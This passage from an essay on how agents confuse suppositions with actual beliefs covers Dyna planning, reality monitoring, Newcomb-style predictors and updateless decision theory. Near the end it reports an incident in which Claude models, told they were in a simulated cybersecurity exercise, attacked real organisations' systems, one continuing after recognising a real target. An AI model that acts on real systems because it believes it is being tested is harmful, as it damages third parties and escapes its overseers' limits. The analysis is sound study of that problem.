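Taylor's agent fails the part of Gendler's quarantining that concerns action. It uses the weight of one half to set the price it pays for an actual ticket, although that weight holds only under the supposition that the die has decided the button's state. No test that looks only at the agent's beliefs would detect this leak, because the agent can still answer 90% when asked how likely a press is, and a record of its assumptions would not contain the claim that the chance is one half.

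Armstrong's construction deliberately separates belief from action in the same way, because the designer wants the premise to govern some of the agent's choices. But a utility function applies to all of them. The weights that stop the agent from guarding its button also determine which tickets it buys and whether it locks the technician out of the garage. An agent with true beliefs can therefore still act on the false premise in decisions where the designer never meant it to apply. The designer could have the agent use the actual probabilities for everything except the button, but she would need to know which decisions affect the button. In the war between Northland and Southland, for example, the agent sends one letter that both places its bet and influences the result.

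## When imagined experience is stored with real experience

The indifferent agents acted on a false premise because a designer had built it into their goals. An agent can also get a false premise from its own memory if it stores simulated results with observed ones and loses track of which are which.

Suppose the delivery agent has driven over the mountain pass ten times and arrived by noon on seven of those trips. It uses the trips to build a world model, which gives arrival by noon a probability of 0.7. The agent then simulates 990 more drives with the model, of which 693 end by noon, and adds them to its log. The log now holds 700 arrivals by noon in 1,000 drives. The estimate is still 0.7, but its calculated standard error, which measures how far off such an estimate is likely to be, has dropped from 0.145 to 0.0145. The estimate looks ten times as precise, even though the simulated drives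 added no new evidence about the pass.

Then the road gets worse, and the next ten real trips all arrive late. The agent's twenty real trips now give an estimate of 7/20, or 0.35, but its log gives 700/1,010, or about 0.69, so the agent keeps promising noon deliveries.

The agent counted each simulated arrival as a real one, although it was only what would happen if the model was right. A column in the log marking each drive as real or simulated would easily prevent this, because the agent could then leave out the simulated drives when it updated its model.

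### One table for both kinds of step

Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, avoids this mistake but mixes the two kinds of experience somewhere else. A Dyna agent learns by trial and error, builds a world model as it goes, and uses the model to practise between real steps. In the version called Dyna-Q, it keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. When a step brings a reward r and leads to a state s′, the agent updates the entry:

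Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − Q(s, a)].

Here V(s′) is the highest entry for s′, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves an entry towards its target, r + γV(s′).

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes an agent that uses the same formula to learn the value of its actions from real steps and from steps simulated by its world model. Only real steps change the world model, so the agent never treats simulated steps as evidence about the world.

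Sutton tested a closely related version in a maze of six by nine squares, where the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal. He averaged the results over 100 runs. An agent that simulated 100 steps for every real one had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through its second trip, it had already worked out moves for a large part of the maze, while an agent that never simulated had learned only the last move before the goal, because each trip added one move to what it knew.

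The agent learned nothing new about the maze from the simulated steps. After one trip, its model already contained the goal and the squares it had crossed, and the agent used the simulations to work out what these implied for each move. Storing those results is the purpose of Dyna. When the model is accurate, this isn't a leak from counterfactual into actual reasoning, because each entry in the table then records what the agent's actual beliefs imply about an action.

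### The value of places that do not exist

In a small, predictable maze, the world model can be a list of what followed each action, so each simulated step repeats a real one. Larger problems need a model that generalises, and such a model can predict states that cannot occur. Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) call these hallucinated states in *Hallucinating Value*. They argue that planning goes wrong when an agent updates the values of real states towards those of simulated ones.

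Suppose the delivery van stands in a yard with a wall on its west side. Everywhere else in town, driving west moves the van one block west, so the model predicts a street behind the wall. There is no street. The van has never been there, so the table's entries for it still have their starting value of 10. Driving west in the yard is really worth 1. The simulated step brings no reward, and if γ is 0.9, its target is

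0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

With α at ½, the entry goes from 1 to 5 after one simulated step, to 7 after two and to 8 after three.

Real attempts pull the entry back towards 1. If the agent simulates the step k times for every real attempt, and α is small, the entry settles near (1 + 9k)/(1 + k). That is 5 when k is 1, about 8.3 when k is 10, and about 8.9 when k is 100. The extra planning that helped in Sutton's maze makes this entry less accurate. If the best real action in the yard is worth 4, the agent drives at the wall instead. It never reaches the street, where it would find out that the 10 is wrong.

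The original fault is a poor model, which is different from a leak. But the table keeps a number based on the imaginary street, with no record of where it came from. If the agent later learns about the wall, the 8.3 stays until further steps, real or simulated, overwrite it. By then it may have raised the entries for neighbouring streets, and the agent can't tell which ones. A program that labelled each conclusion with its assumptions could withdraw every conclusion that relied on the imaginary street at once.

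An imaginary place with a low value can do longer-lasting damage because the agent avoids the action that seems to lead there, so it never collects the observations that would correct its model.

### Five ways to copy a value

Jafferjee and colleagues compared ways of running Dyna that differ in which states they copy values from. A successor model predicts what follows an action, while a predecessor model predicts which earlier state could have led to the current one. The agent can update values after each step of an imagined path, or add up the rewards along the whole path and update the value of the state at one end from the value at the other.

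| Update rule | State whose value changes | State it copies from | Result in Borderworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step successor | each state on the path | the next, imagined state | stops improving |
| Multi-step successor | the real state at the start | the imagined state at the end | stops improving |
| One-step predecessor | each imagined earlier state | the state after it, often imagined | stops improving |
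| One-step predecessor, one step back only | an imagined earlier state | a real state | beats learning without a model |
| Multi-step predecessor | the earliest imagined state | the real state where the path ends | beats learning without a model |

Borderworld is a grid with a reward at the centre and a border that the agent can never enter. The researchers gave the agent a model that was perfect except that it predicted steps towards the border would lead into it. They also gave unvisited states high starting values. On average over ten runs, agents using the first three rules earned some reward early on and then almost none. After 100,000 steps, their tables showed high values beside the border, where there had never been a reward. An agent that used the same formula on real steps alone did not fail in this way, so the planning must have caused the failure.

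The researchers built the error and the tempting values into Borderworld, so it shows that the mechanism can make an agent fail but gives little evidence of how often this happens. It also shows the effect fading. When a rule also updates imaginary states, and these lead only to one another, each round of planning multiplies their values by γ. With γ at 0.9, a value of 10 falls to 9, then 8.1, and is below 1 after 22 full rounds. Jafferjee and colleagues saw border values drop under two of the failing rules, but the agent was pursuing those values in the meantime.

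The next experiments used three standard test problems with no planted errors: balancing a pole on a cart, catching falling objects, and crossing a space with puddles. A neural network learned the world model during the task, and the starting values were random. Averaged over 30 runs, the three rules that copy from imagined states did worse than learning without a model, and the other two did better. On the pole problem, those two reached the best policy after about 5,000 real steps, while the agent without a model had not reached it after 20,000.

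The results in a longer version of *Hallucinating Value* are more mixed. There the researchers trained the world model beforehand, on 100,000 steps from an agent that acted at random half the time. In the pole task, two of the rules that copy from imagined states now beat learning without a model. In the puddle task, the rule that goes back only one step never copies from an imagined state, but it still did worse than learning without a model, probably because it spread values through the table too slowly. The multi-step predecessor rule did best overall, but where an agent copies its values from is clearly only one of several influences on performance.

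Copying values only from real states also leaves some errors in place, because a backward model can predict a road that doesn't exist. If it predicts that the depot is one block from a customer when the real distance is ten, the depot's value rises towards 0.9 times the customer's, which is too high, although the value is still copied from a place the agent has visited. Several different states may also lead to the same state by the same action, so a backward model can't always determine which one came before.

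Invented values can also help an agent. One of Sutton's agents gave each action a bonus that grew with the time since the agent had last tried it, and spread this bonus through its table by simulation. When Sutton opened a shortcut in the maze after 3,000 steps, only this agent found it. The bonus was not real reward, but it led the agent to places it could reach, and trying an action removed its bonus. In a maze that never changed, the agent would have lost a little reward by checking so often.

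### Marking, weighting and limiting simulated steps

Jafferjee and colleagues also limit how much simulation the agent uses. The agent plans from a queue of paths, starting with the highest priority. It multiplies each path's priority by βⁿ, where n is the number of times it has fed the model's predictions back into the model. With β at ½, a path with n = 3 has an eighth of the priority it would otherwise have. In two of the three test problems, a value of β between 0 and 1 worked best. Longer simulations give the agent more varied practice, but the model's small errors build up. Some earlier methods cut simulated paths short, or gave them less weight, when the model's predictions seemed uncertain.

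Newer systems also keep imagined experience separate from stored experience. Dreamer, an algorithm that Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, stores real experience and learns its world model from it. It trains its policy on short imagined sequences that start from stored real states, and its value estimates partly on real sequences. Because it doesn't store the imagined sequences, its world model is protected from the error in the delivery agent's log. The imagined sequences still affect the network's weights, where their effects mix with those of real sequences.

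If an agent labels each stored step as real or simulated, it can give the simulated steps less weight from the start and delete them whenever it replaces the model that produced them. But once the agent has used a simulated step to update a value, the label can't help it undo the effect, because the value is a single number that combines both sources. A designer could keep a second table of values that only real steps may change, and treat a large gap between the tables as a warning that simulations may have distorted the first. But its values would improve as slowly as those of Sutton's agent without simulations, so for a long time many of the gaps would only reflect how little real experience the agent had.

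A label also has no effect if the learner ignores it. Language models that repeat errors from their own marked turns seem to ignore the marking.

Holtman lets an agent's record begin with observations from a simulator, which is easier to defend than the 990 imagined drives. The agent's own model contains only what the agent has already learned, but the agent can learn something new from a simulator that engineers built from maps and tests of the van's brakes. The simulator's errors also go into the record. If the chance of a noon arrival is 0.7 in the simulator and 0.35 in reality, then 1,000 simulated drives followed by 1,000 real ones give an average estimate of 0.525. An agent that knew which drives were simulated could move to the real figure much sooner.

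### How people tell what they imagined

Human memory appears to store experiences without tags that identify them as real or imagined, as the neuroscientist Jon Simons explains in an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. People judge a memory's origin by comparing its features with what they expect real and imagined events to be like. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out this account in 1981 and called the process reality monitoring.

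According to Johnson and Raye, memories of things people perceived contain, on average, more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of things people imagined contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. Suppose a driver wonders whether she locked her van. She probably did if she remembers the cold handle and a dog barking across the street, and probably didn't if she mostly remembers reminding herself to do it. She weighs such features together, but she may still mistake a vivid, effortless image for a memory of a real event, or believe she only thought of a real event that she hardly noticed.

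People can tell fairly well whether a memory came from themselves or from outside. In *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, Raye and Johnson (1980) report two experiments in which college students did this more easily than they told two outside sources apart. This fits the theory that people judge a memory's source by the kind of memory it is, since two outside sources leave similar kinds.

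Henkel and Franklin's *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects* reports three studies in which people were more likely to claim they had seen an object they had only imagined if it looked like, or was related to, something they had actually seen. The more such things they had seen, the more often they made the mistake, as the theory predicts. If each memory instead carried a label marking it as real or imagined, the other objects a person had seen would not affect how often they made this mistake.

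Neuroscientists have studied a similar judgement at the moment of seeing. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023), Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming had people imagine a pattern of stripes while they looked at visual noise. Each person had only one critical trial, in which a real pattern could appear faintly in the noise, because a longer series would have taught people to expect real patterns. People reported a real pattern more often when they had been imagining the same one. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain mixes the imagined and real signals and treats the result as real if it is strong enough. For example, if the threshold were 10, an imagined signal of 4 and a real signal of 7 would pass it together, though neither would alone.

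In 2025 Dijkstra and colleagues used brain scans to look for this combined signal. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that helps process what people see, predicted whether participants would judge a pattern to be real, including on some occasions when they had only imagined it. The combined signal resembles an entry in Dyna's table, since both merge two sources into one quantity. But a person usually has other clues, such as knowing that she was trying to picture something.

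Failures of reality monitoring range from ordinary mix-ups to symptoms of mental illness such as hallucinations, according to *Brain Mechanisms of Reality Monitoring*. The ordinary mix-ups are the better comparison for a planner, because people make them about actions they have only considered.

### Remembering an imagined action as performed

Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination inflation for action events*, ran two experiments with three sessions each. In the first session, people heard simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick". They carried out some of the actions, imagined carrying out others, and only heard the instructions for the rest. In the second session, ten minutes, a day, a week or two weeks later, they imagined performing actions one, three or five times. Some of these actions were new. In the last session, they reported which actions had come up in the first session,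 and whether they had performed, imagined or only heard them then.

The more often people had imagined an action in the second session, the more often they falsely remembered performing it in the first. This was true both of actions they had only heard about and of actions the first session had not included.

In earlier studies, researchers asked people how confident they were that certain events had happened in their childhood, had them imagine some of the events, and then asked again. Imagining an event raised their confidence. But the researchers could not easily check what had happened, and imagining might have helped someone recall a real event. Goff and Roediger knew what each person had done in the first session, so they could tell whether someone who claimed to have broken a toothpick had really done it.

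Thomas and Loftus (2002), in *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination*, tested this effect in 210 people, using ordinary actions, such as flipping a coin, and strange ones, such as sitting on dice. People imagined the actions a day after the first session and took the memory test two weeks later. More imagining again led to more false memories, including memories of doing the strange actions, which one might expect people to remember correctly.

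People also confuse imagined actions with real ones outside the laboratory. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, participants walked around a campus and either performed or imagined various actions, including the one in the title. Others watched the experimenter perform the actions or imagined the experimenter doing so. On a second walk a day later, they went through some of the actions again along with new ones. Imagining a familiar or bizarre action just once led some people to remember it two weeks later as something they or the experimenter had done.

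Nichols and Stich's students knew, right after a game of pretence, that the scene had not been real. Goff and Roediger's results suggest that people can keep the imagined and the real apart while they are supposing something, but less well later in memory. A driver who imagines several times on Monday that she is posting a customer's parcel may remember on Friday that she posted it, when she only imagined doing so.

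*The effect of imagination inflation on memory*, a summary from Pacific Union College, cites two studies in which warning people just before the memory test, a week or two after they had done the imagining, reduced the number of false memories. The warning came too late to change what people had stored, so they must still have had some information about the source that they would otherwise not have used. By contrast, an entry of 8.3 in Dyna's table has no features that could show whether it came from real or imagined experience.

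### Imagined routes across quicksand

People who never confuse a simulation with a real event may still hope to learn about the world from the simulation. Yang and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences*, tested this with a grid of eight by three tiles. Some tiles were always sand, while others turned to quicksand on 80% of days, and the two kinds looked the same. On each trial, people planned a complete route from one side to the other, then watched a figure walk it and saw whether the tiles it stepped on were sand or quicksand. The start, the goal and some road blocks changed from trial to trial, so nobody could succeed by memorising one path.

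The first study had 60 participants in three groups, and each person made 15 journeys on each of four grids. One group only made the journeys. After each journey, the second group planned a route for an imagined new day, from a different starting point. The third group planned a better route for the day that had just passed, starting from a tile on the path they had taken. Neither planning group found out how the imagined route would have gone.

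Everyone improved with practice, but the people who imagined alternatives did not improve more than the others. The counterfactual group's real routes crossed an estimated 4.67 unsafe tiles and the new-day group's crossed 4.82, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates. The group that only made journeys did about as well as the counterfactual group.

A second study compared two groups, 98 people in all, one with counterfactual routes and one without. It ended with an exam in which they marked every tile as safe or unsafe. The two groups' scores differed by an estimated 0.24 tiles out of 24. The data were compatible with the counterfactual group scoring anywhere from about 1 tile lower to 1.5 tiles higher, so a small benefit is possible. To check whether the counterfactual group had learned more about the tiles that mattered most for getting across, Yang and Gerstenberg worked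 out the routes that a rational planner would choose from each person's answers. Those routes were no safer for the counterfactual group.

The people who imagined routes had taken the task seriously, because their imagined routes contained fewer unsafe tiles than the ones they had taken. But they imagined these routes on the same day, with the revealed tiles still in view, so they could avoid quicksand they had just seen, and the improvement was not a sign of new knowledge. When the second group had to plan for a new day, their imagined routes crossed an estimated 3.33 unsafe tiles, compared with 3.49 for a planner that knew nothing about the grid.

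The probabilities show why an imagined crossing should not change anyone's view of a tile. Say a tile is as likely to be unsafe as safe. If the figure steps on it and finds sand, the chance that the tile is unsafe falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17.

If it finds quicksand, the chance that the tile is unsafe rises to 1. The step is informative because its outcome depends on the grid. When a person imagines the step, the outcome comes from her own beliefs. She may picture dry sand because she already gives it a probability of 0.6, but the real tile doesn't affect what she pictures. If she treated two imagined dry crossings as observations, she would lower the chance that the tile was unsafe from 0.5 to less than 0.04 and walk onto it with confidence.

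She can still learn from her imagined routes. Suppose one route crosses two doubtful tiles, with chances of 1/6 and 1/2 of being unsafe, and another crosses one tile that is certainly unsafe. On average, she should meet quicksand 0.8 × (1/6 + 1/2), or about 0.53, times on the first route and 0.8 times on the second. She may not know that the first route is better until she works this out, even though her beliefs already include everything she needs. Yang and Gerstenberg cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who calls this kind of learning "representational extraction". Chess players do it when they use the rules to work out which squares a move would leave unguarded.

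Simulation had little to add on the quicksand grid, because anyone who remembered the unsafe tiles could easily plan a route around them. The hard part was finding and remembering the tiles. Yang and Gerstenberg suggest that simulation might help more when the right policy is complicated. Their other explanations are that planning the extra routes may have used up effort people needed for remembering, or that people in both groups may have been imagining alternatives without being asked. If a learner's model is still poor, practising in it could even do harm, as it did in Borderworld.

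*On the instrumental value of hypothetical and counterfactual thought*, by Icard, Cushman and Knobe, reaches a more favourable result because it assumes that an agent's estimate of an action becomes more accurate each time the agent simulates it. In the paper's model, a simulated success or failure counts exactly like an observed one. Computer agents choose among 10, 25 or 100 actions with unknown chances of success, and they simulate actions between real choices. Agents that mostly simulate actions they already think are good generally go on to choose better ones. The assumption is reasonable for someone who knows a great deal about an action and has not yet thought it through, but not for a person looking at a tile she has never seen anyone cross.

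Yang and Gerstenberg's exam showed no sign that people had confused their imagined routes with real ones, but it was not a sensitive test of this. A person who had imagined crossing an untried tile might have marked it safe for that reason, and on some tiles she would have been right by luck, so her total score might have looked like everyone else's. To detect the confusion, one would have to compare how people marked the untried tiles they had imagined crossing with how they marked the other untried tiles.

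## When the agent itself may be the imagined one

The people who imagined routes across quicksand knew which walks they had watched and which they had only pictured. An agent can lack this knowledge when somebody else does the imagining. To find out what an agent would do in some situation, a predictor may run a copy of it with the same program and the same inputs the agent would have if the situation were real. Only the predictor is supposing the situation, so the copy takes what it sees as fact.

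### Two visible boxes

In the usual form of Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see whether the second box holds $1,000,000. In another version, both boxes are transparent, and the first always holds $1,000. Before the agent arrives, the predictor simulates the agent seeing $1,000,000 in the second box. The predictor then puts $1,000,000 in the real second box if the simulated agent takes only that box, and leaves it empty if the simulated agent takes both.

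An agent that takes both boxes whenever it sees the million ends up with only $1,000. In the predictor's simulation, the agent looks at the right-hand box, concludes "the money is there", and takes both boxes because the left one adds $1,000. The predictor therefore leaves the real right-hand box empty, so the agent reasons from a full box only in the simulation. An agent that takes only the right-hand box when it sees the million gets the million.

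| If the right-hand box is full, takes | If it is empty, takes | Predictor | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| right box only | right box only | fills it | $1,000,000 |
| right box only | both | fills it | $1,000,000 |
| both | both | leaves it empty | $1,000 |
| both | right box only | leaves it empty | $0 |

The last row shows why the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If it had to fill the box exactly when the agent would go on to take one box, it could not succeed with this agent, which would prove the prediction wrong whether the box was full or empty. But every agent in the table has a definite response to a full box.

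Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, as in the usual version. Evidential theory now does too, because leaving the $1,000 gives no further evidence of the million to an agent that has already seen it. This assumes the predictor errs 1% of the time, since with a perfect predictor the evidential agent would have to condition on an event of probability zero. An agent that always takes both boxes averages $11,000, as in the usual version, while the agent in the second row averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The two theories differ in how they suppose an action, but both treat the full box as a fact before supposing one.

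A dependency record wouldn't catch the mistake, since "the box is full" reaches the agent as an observation and rests on no declared assumption. The agent could instead allow for the possibility that it is the simulated one. Say it cares only about real money and gives this possibility probability p. If it is in the simulation, taking one box means that the real agent leaves with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. Even a causal agent should then take one box when

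999,000p > 1,000(1 − p),

which holds whenever p is above 0.001.

### Agents that nobody runs

This repair works only if somebody actually runs a copy of the agent, and a predictor may not need to. Someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can guess, without running it, that it would turn 10,000 into 20,000. A predictor might similarly judge from an agent's past choices what the agent would do in front of a full box. If the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves the box empty. How the agent would respond to a full box has then determined what the agent gets, even though nobody ever sees one, even in a simulation.

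Benja Fallenstein introduced the term "l-zombie" for a person who could have existed but doesn't. More precisely, an l-zombie is a program that would compute that person's thoughts if anyone ran it, but nobody does. The name is short for "logical philosophical zombie". Philosophical zombies behave like people but have no experiences. Fallenstein doubts that l-zombies exist, since every possible person may exist somewhere in a large enough universe, but uses the idea to ask what anyone can infer from their own experience.

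If somebody ran an l-zombie's program, it would produce the sentence "I have conscious experiences, so I can't be an l-zombie." Actual people say this for the same reasons. If the inference is therefore worthless, and possible people vastly outnumber actual ones, everyone should conclude that they are probably l-zombies. Fallenstein finds that unacceptable and proposes letting everyone draw the inference anyway. The l-zombies would be wrong, but their programs are never run, so everyone who actually draws the inference is right. This does no harm as long as the l-zombies' answers don't affect the actual world.

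A predictor can make l-zombies matter. In Fallenstein's example, a predictor tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, the predictor tells the agent so and asks whether to save humanity or destroy it. If it lands tails, the predictor asks nothing. It saves humanity if it predicts that the agent would have answered "destroy" after heads, and destroys humanity if it predicts "save". An agent that goes by what it has heard answers "save", so humanity survives one time in 1,000. If the agent would instead answer "destroy", humanity survives 999 times in 1,000. When the coin lands tails, the agent that hears "heads" is an l-zombie, but its answer still determines whether humanity survives.

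Fallenstein concludes that the agent should answer "destroy" and be deeply sad about it. Given what it has observed, the agent should still believe that the coin landed heads and that humanity is about to end, but it should not base its choice on that observation.

Some readers objected that an l-zombie never thinks or says anything, so anyone who wonders whether they are one can rule it out. The reply was that the argument needs only a fact about what the program would output, which exists even if the program never runs, just as pi has a googolth digit even if nobody calculates it. Another reader argued that working out every step of a program is the same as running it. That may be true, but a predictor that guesses from past behaviour doesn't work out every step.

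### Choosing before looking

Updateless decision theory lets the agent choose without settling whether it is real, simulated or an l-zombie. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) first set it out. Dai treats the agent as a program that takes everything it remembers and perceives as input and returns an output. The agent considers possible worlds, each written as a program, and finds where its own program receives that input, including inside a predictor. It then picks the output with the best expected consequences across all these worlds, without first discarding those where the input never actually occurs.

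A later version chooses responses to all possible inputs at once. If P(w) is the probability of world w before any observation, the value of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(what happens in w if the agent follows π),

with the sum taken over all worlds. For the visible boxes, this amounts to comparing the rows of the table. With the 1% error, the second row beats the first by $10, because its agent at least collects the $1,000 when the predictor wrongly leaves the right-hand box empty.

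An updateless agent can still learn from experience. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the next ball is red and is scored for accuracy. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as if the agent had updated its beliefs. The same holds whenever the agent's response to an observation matters only in worlds where it makes that observation. The other worlds then add the same amount to every policy, so they don't affect which policy is best. The delivery agent's policy for a reliable sign at the fork meets this condition, so the agent can choose it at the depot or at the fork with the same result.

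Updating can also go wrong in the opposite direction, by giving the agent powers it doesn't have. In a milder version of another of Fallenstein's examples, a predictor wakes an agent in the year 2100, when humanity has either flourished or died out, with equal probability. It gives the agent a button that does nothing except cost it $100. It hands over the button if humanity flourished and it predicted a press, or if humanity died out and it predicted no press. With a 1% error rate,

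P(flourished | has the button, policy is to press) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99.

For a policy of not pressing, the figure is 0.01. An agent that updates in this way for each policy presses the button and thinks it has almost certainly saved humanity. The updateless agent doesn't press it, because humanity's chances are one half under either policy and pressing only costs money. A causal agent wouldn't press it either, so the case counts against updating separately for each policy, not against all updating. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) still argues for combining evidential theory with conclusions that agents draw from their own place in the world.

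### Paying for a coin that landed the other way

The one-boxer in front of the visible boxes ends up rich. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an agent that follows the same reasoning and ends up poorer. A predictor known to be honest tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

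0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs $100.

The updateless agent pays. Nesov rules out the reasons that would make this easier to accept. The predictor will never return, so the agent gains no reputation by paying. The coin was also bound to land as it did, so no other version of the agent collects $10,000 in a parallel branch. The agent gives up actual money for a benefit that exists only in a world that did not occur.

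Causal and evidential agents refuse to pay. But if they had heard of the deal before the toss, both would have signed a contract that fined them $1,000 for refusing, so each would pay to stop itself from later following its own theory. Defenders of paying regard this as a defect, since an agent that could rewrite its program would remove it. In discussing Nesov's problem, one of them asks the reader to imagine that the coin had landed heads and the predictor had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but you would have refused." Anyone who heard this would wish to be a person who pays, and being that person requires paying after tails.

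In 2010 Fallenstein argued for refusing to pay, believing that the only reason to pay was the wish to bind oneself. The argument imagined a coin tossed a million years ago that would have turned the sky green had it landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody ever had a reason to bind themselves to pay. Fallenstein's view changed with the idea of l-zombies. If the sky were green, the people who remember a blue one would be l-zombies, and the predictor could still base its decision on what they would do. On this view, the agent has to choose as if it did not yet know the colour of the sky.

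As with the boxes, the agent might try to make the payment less strange by supposing that it could be the predictor's simulation and that its payment could earn a real $10,000. But it is unclear what probability the agent should give this. In a variant that one reader proposed, the predictor asks for $101 and would have given only $100, so a policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. Suppose the predictor runs two simulations to make its prediction. An agent that counts copies of itself gives a probability of 2/3 to being simulated, compares an expected gain of 2/3 × $100 with an expected loss of 1/3 × $101, and pays. With only one simulation, the agent would refuse, even though the second simulation doesn't change the payoffs.

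Another reader of Nesov's problem imagined an opposite predictor, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the original one. If the agent will meet the opposite predictor with probability p and the original with probability 1 − p, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Someone who has just met the original predictor would normally ignore the other one, but an updateless agent has to keep using the probability it gave to each before meeting either. One reader asked why anyone should rely on old probabilities when they have better ones. The objection is serious for a long-lived agent, because if its starting probabilities are bad, experience will never change the weights it uses to choose its policy.

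### Acting on what one sees

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a more basic objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a close relative of updateless theory in which an agent considers what would happen if the theory recommended each action. Schwarz argues that someone who can see the million should take both boxes, because what the right-hand box would have held under a different recommendation is irrelevant to her. He makes the same point about a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under the theory, she should refuse, because blackmailers would probably not have targeted someone who refuses to pay. But she is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is not one of her options.

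The supporters answer that agents who follow their theory end up better off. According to Schwarz, this depends on which agents one compares. Among agents who see a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,001,000 and those who take one get $1,000,000. Among agents who see an empty box, those who take both get $1,000 and those who take one get nothing. One-boxers do better overall only because they are far more likely to see a full box. Schwarz accepts that an engineer trying to build a successful agent would take this into account, though the result would still depend on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might set out to punish agents that follow the theory. He denies that the one-boxers' better overall results show which choice is rational for an agent already looking at the boxes.

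Of his cases, the most awkward for functional decision theory involves no predictor. A woman is sure that having children would make her miserable. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. The theory therefore recommends that she have children, even though she already exists and her decision can't change that.

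Schwarz also suggests that designers could get many of the same benefits by changing what an agent wants. A causal agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, so a blackmailer who knew this would leave it alone. Such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks situations like that practically never arise. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement about blackmail from premises the other accepts. Functional decision theory also requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, which raises the same difficulties as the five-and-ten problem.

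### Taking the actual world for an exercise

An agent that considers whether it is in a simulation can also make the reverse mistake. In the discussion of Nesov's problem, one reader replaced the $100 payment in the predictor's deal with the murder of fifteen people, and another said he would agree if he trusted the predictor. A third objected that anyone who seemed to face this choice would more likely have gone insane than have met such a predictor. Someone who had only imagined the predictor and accepted the deal would kill fifteen people for nothing.

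AI models have mistaken real systems for a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told three Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration let the models reach real organisations' systems, which they treated as part of the exercise. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real. Another suspected that its target was real but convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The third stopped when it concluded that its target was not part of the exercise, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Anthropic cautions that the three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

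The models believed they were in a simulation because their developer had told them so, and most of what they did followed from that belief. This differs from a leak inside one agent's planning, where the agent supposes something and then forgets that it was a supposition. The models were more like the delivery agent that heard a false radio report about the pass. Even a perfect record of their assumptions would have listed "this is a simulation" as an actual belief, with the developer's instructions as the reason. Accurate instructions or a properly sealed network would have prevented the error.

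An agent that can't tell a test from the real thing has to act the same way in both, so it should weigh both before it acts. Say an action is worth 1 in a test and does 1,000 worth of harm in the actual world. If the agent is 99% sure that it is in a test, the action has an expected value of

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01,

and the agent should hold back, although it is probably right about where it is. At 99.99% the value is about +0.9, and the agent goes ahead. Weighing both possibilities therefore gives little protection when a developer has assured the agent that nothing around it is real.
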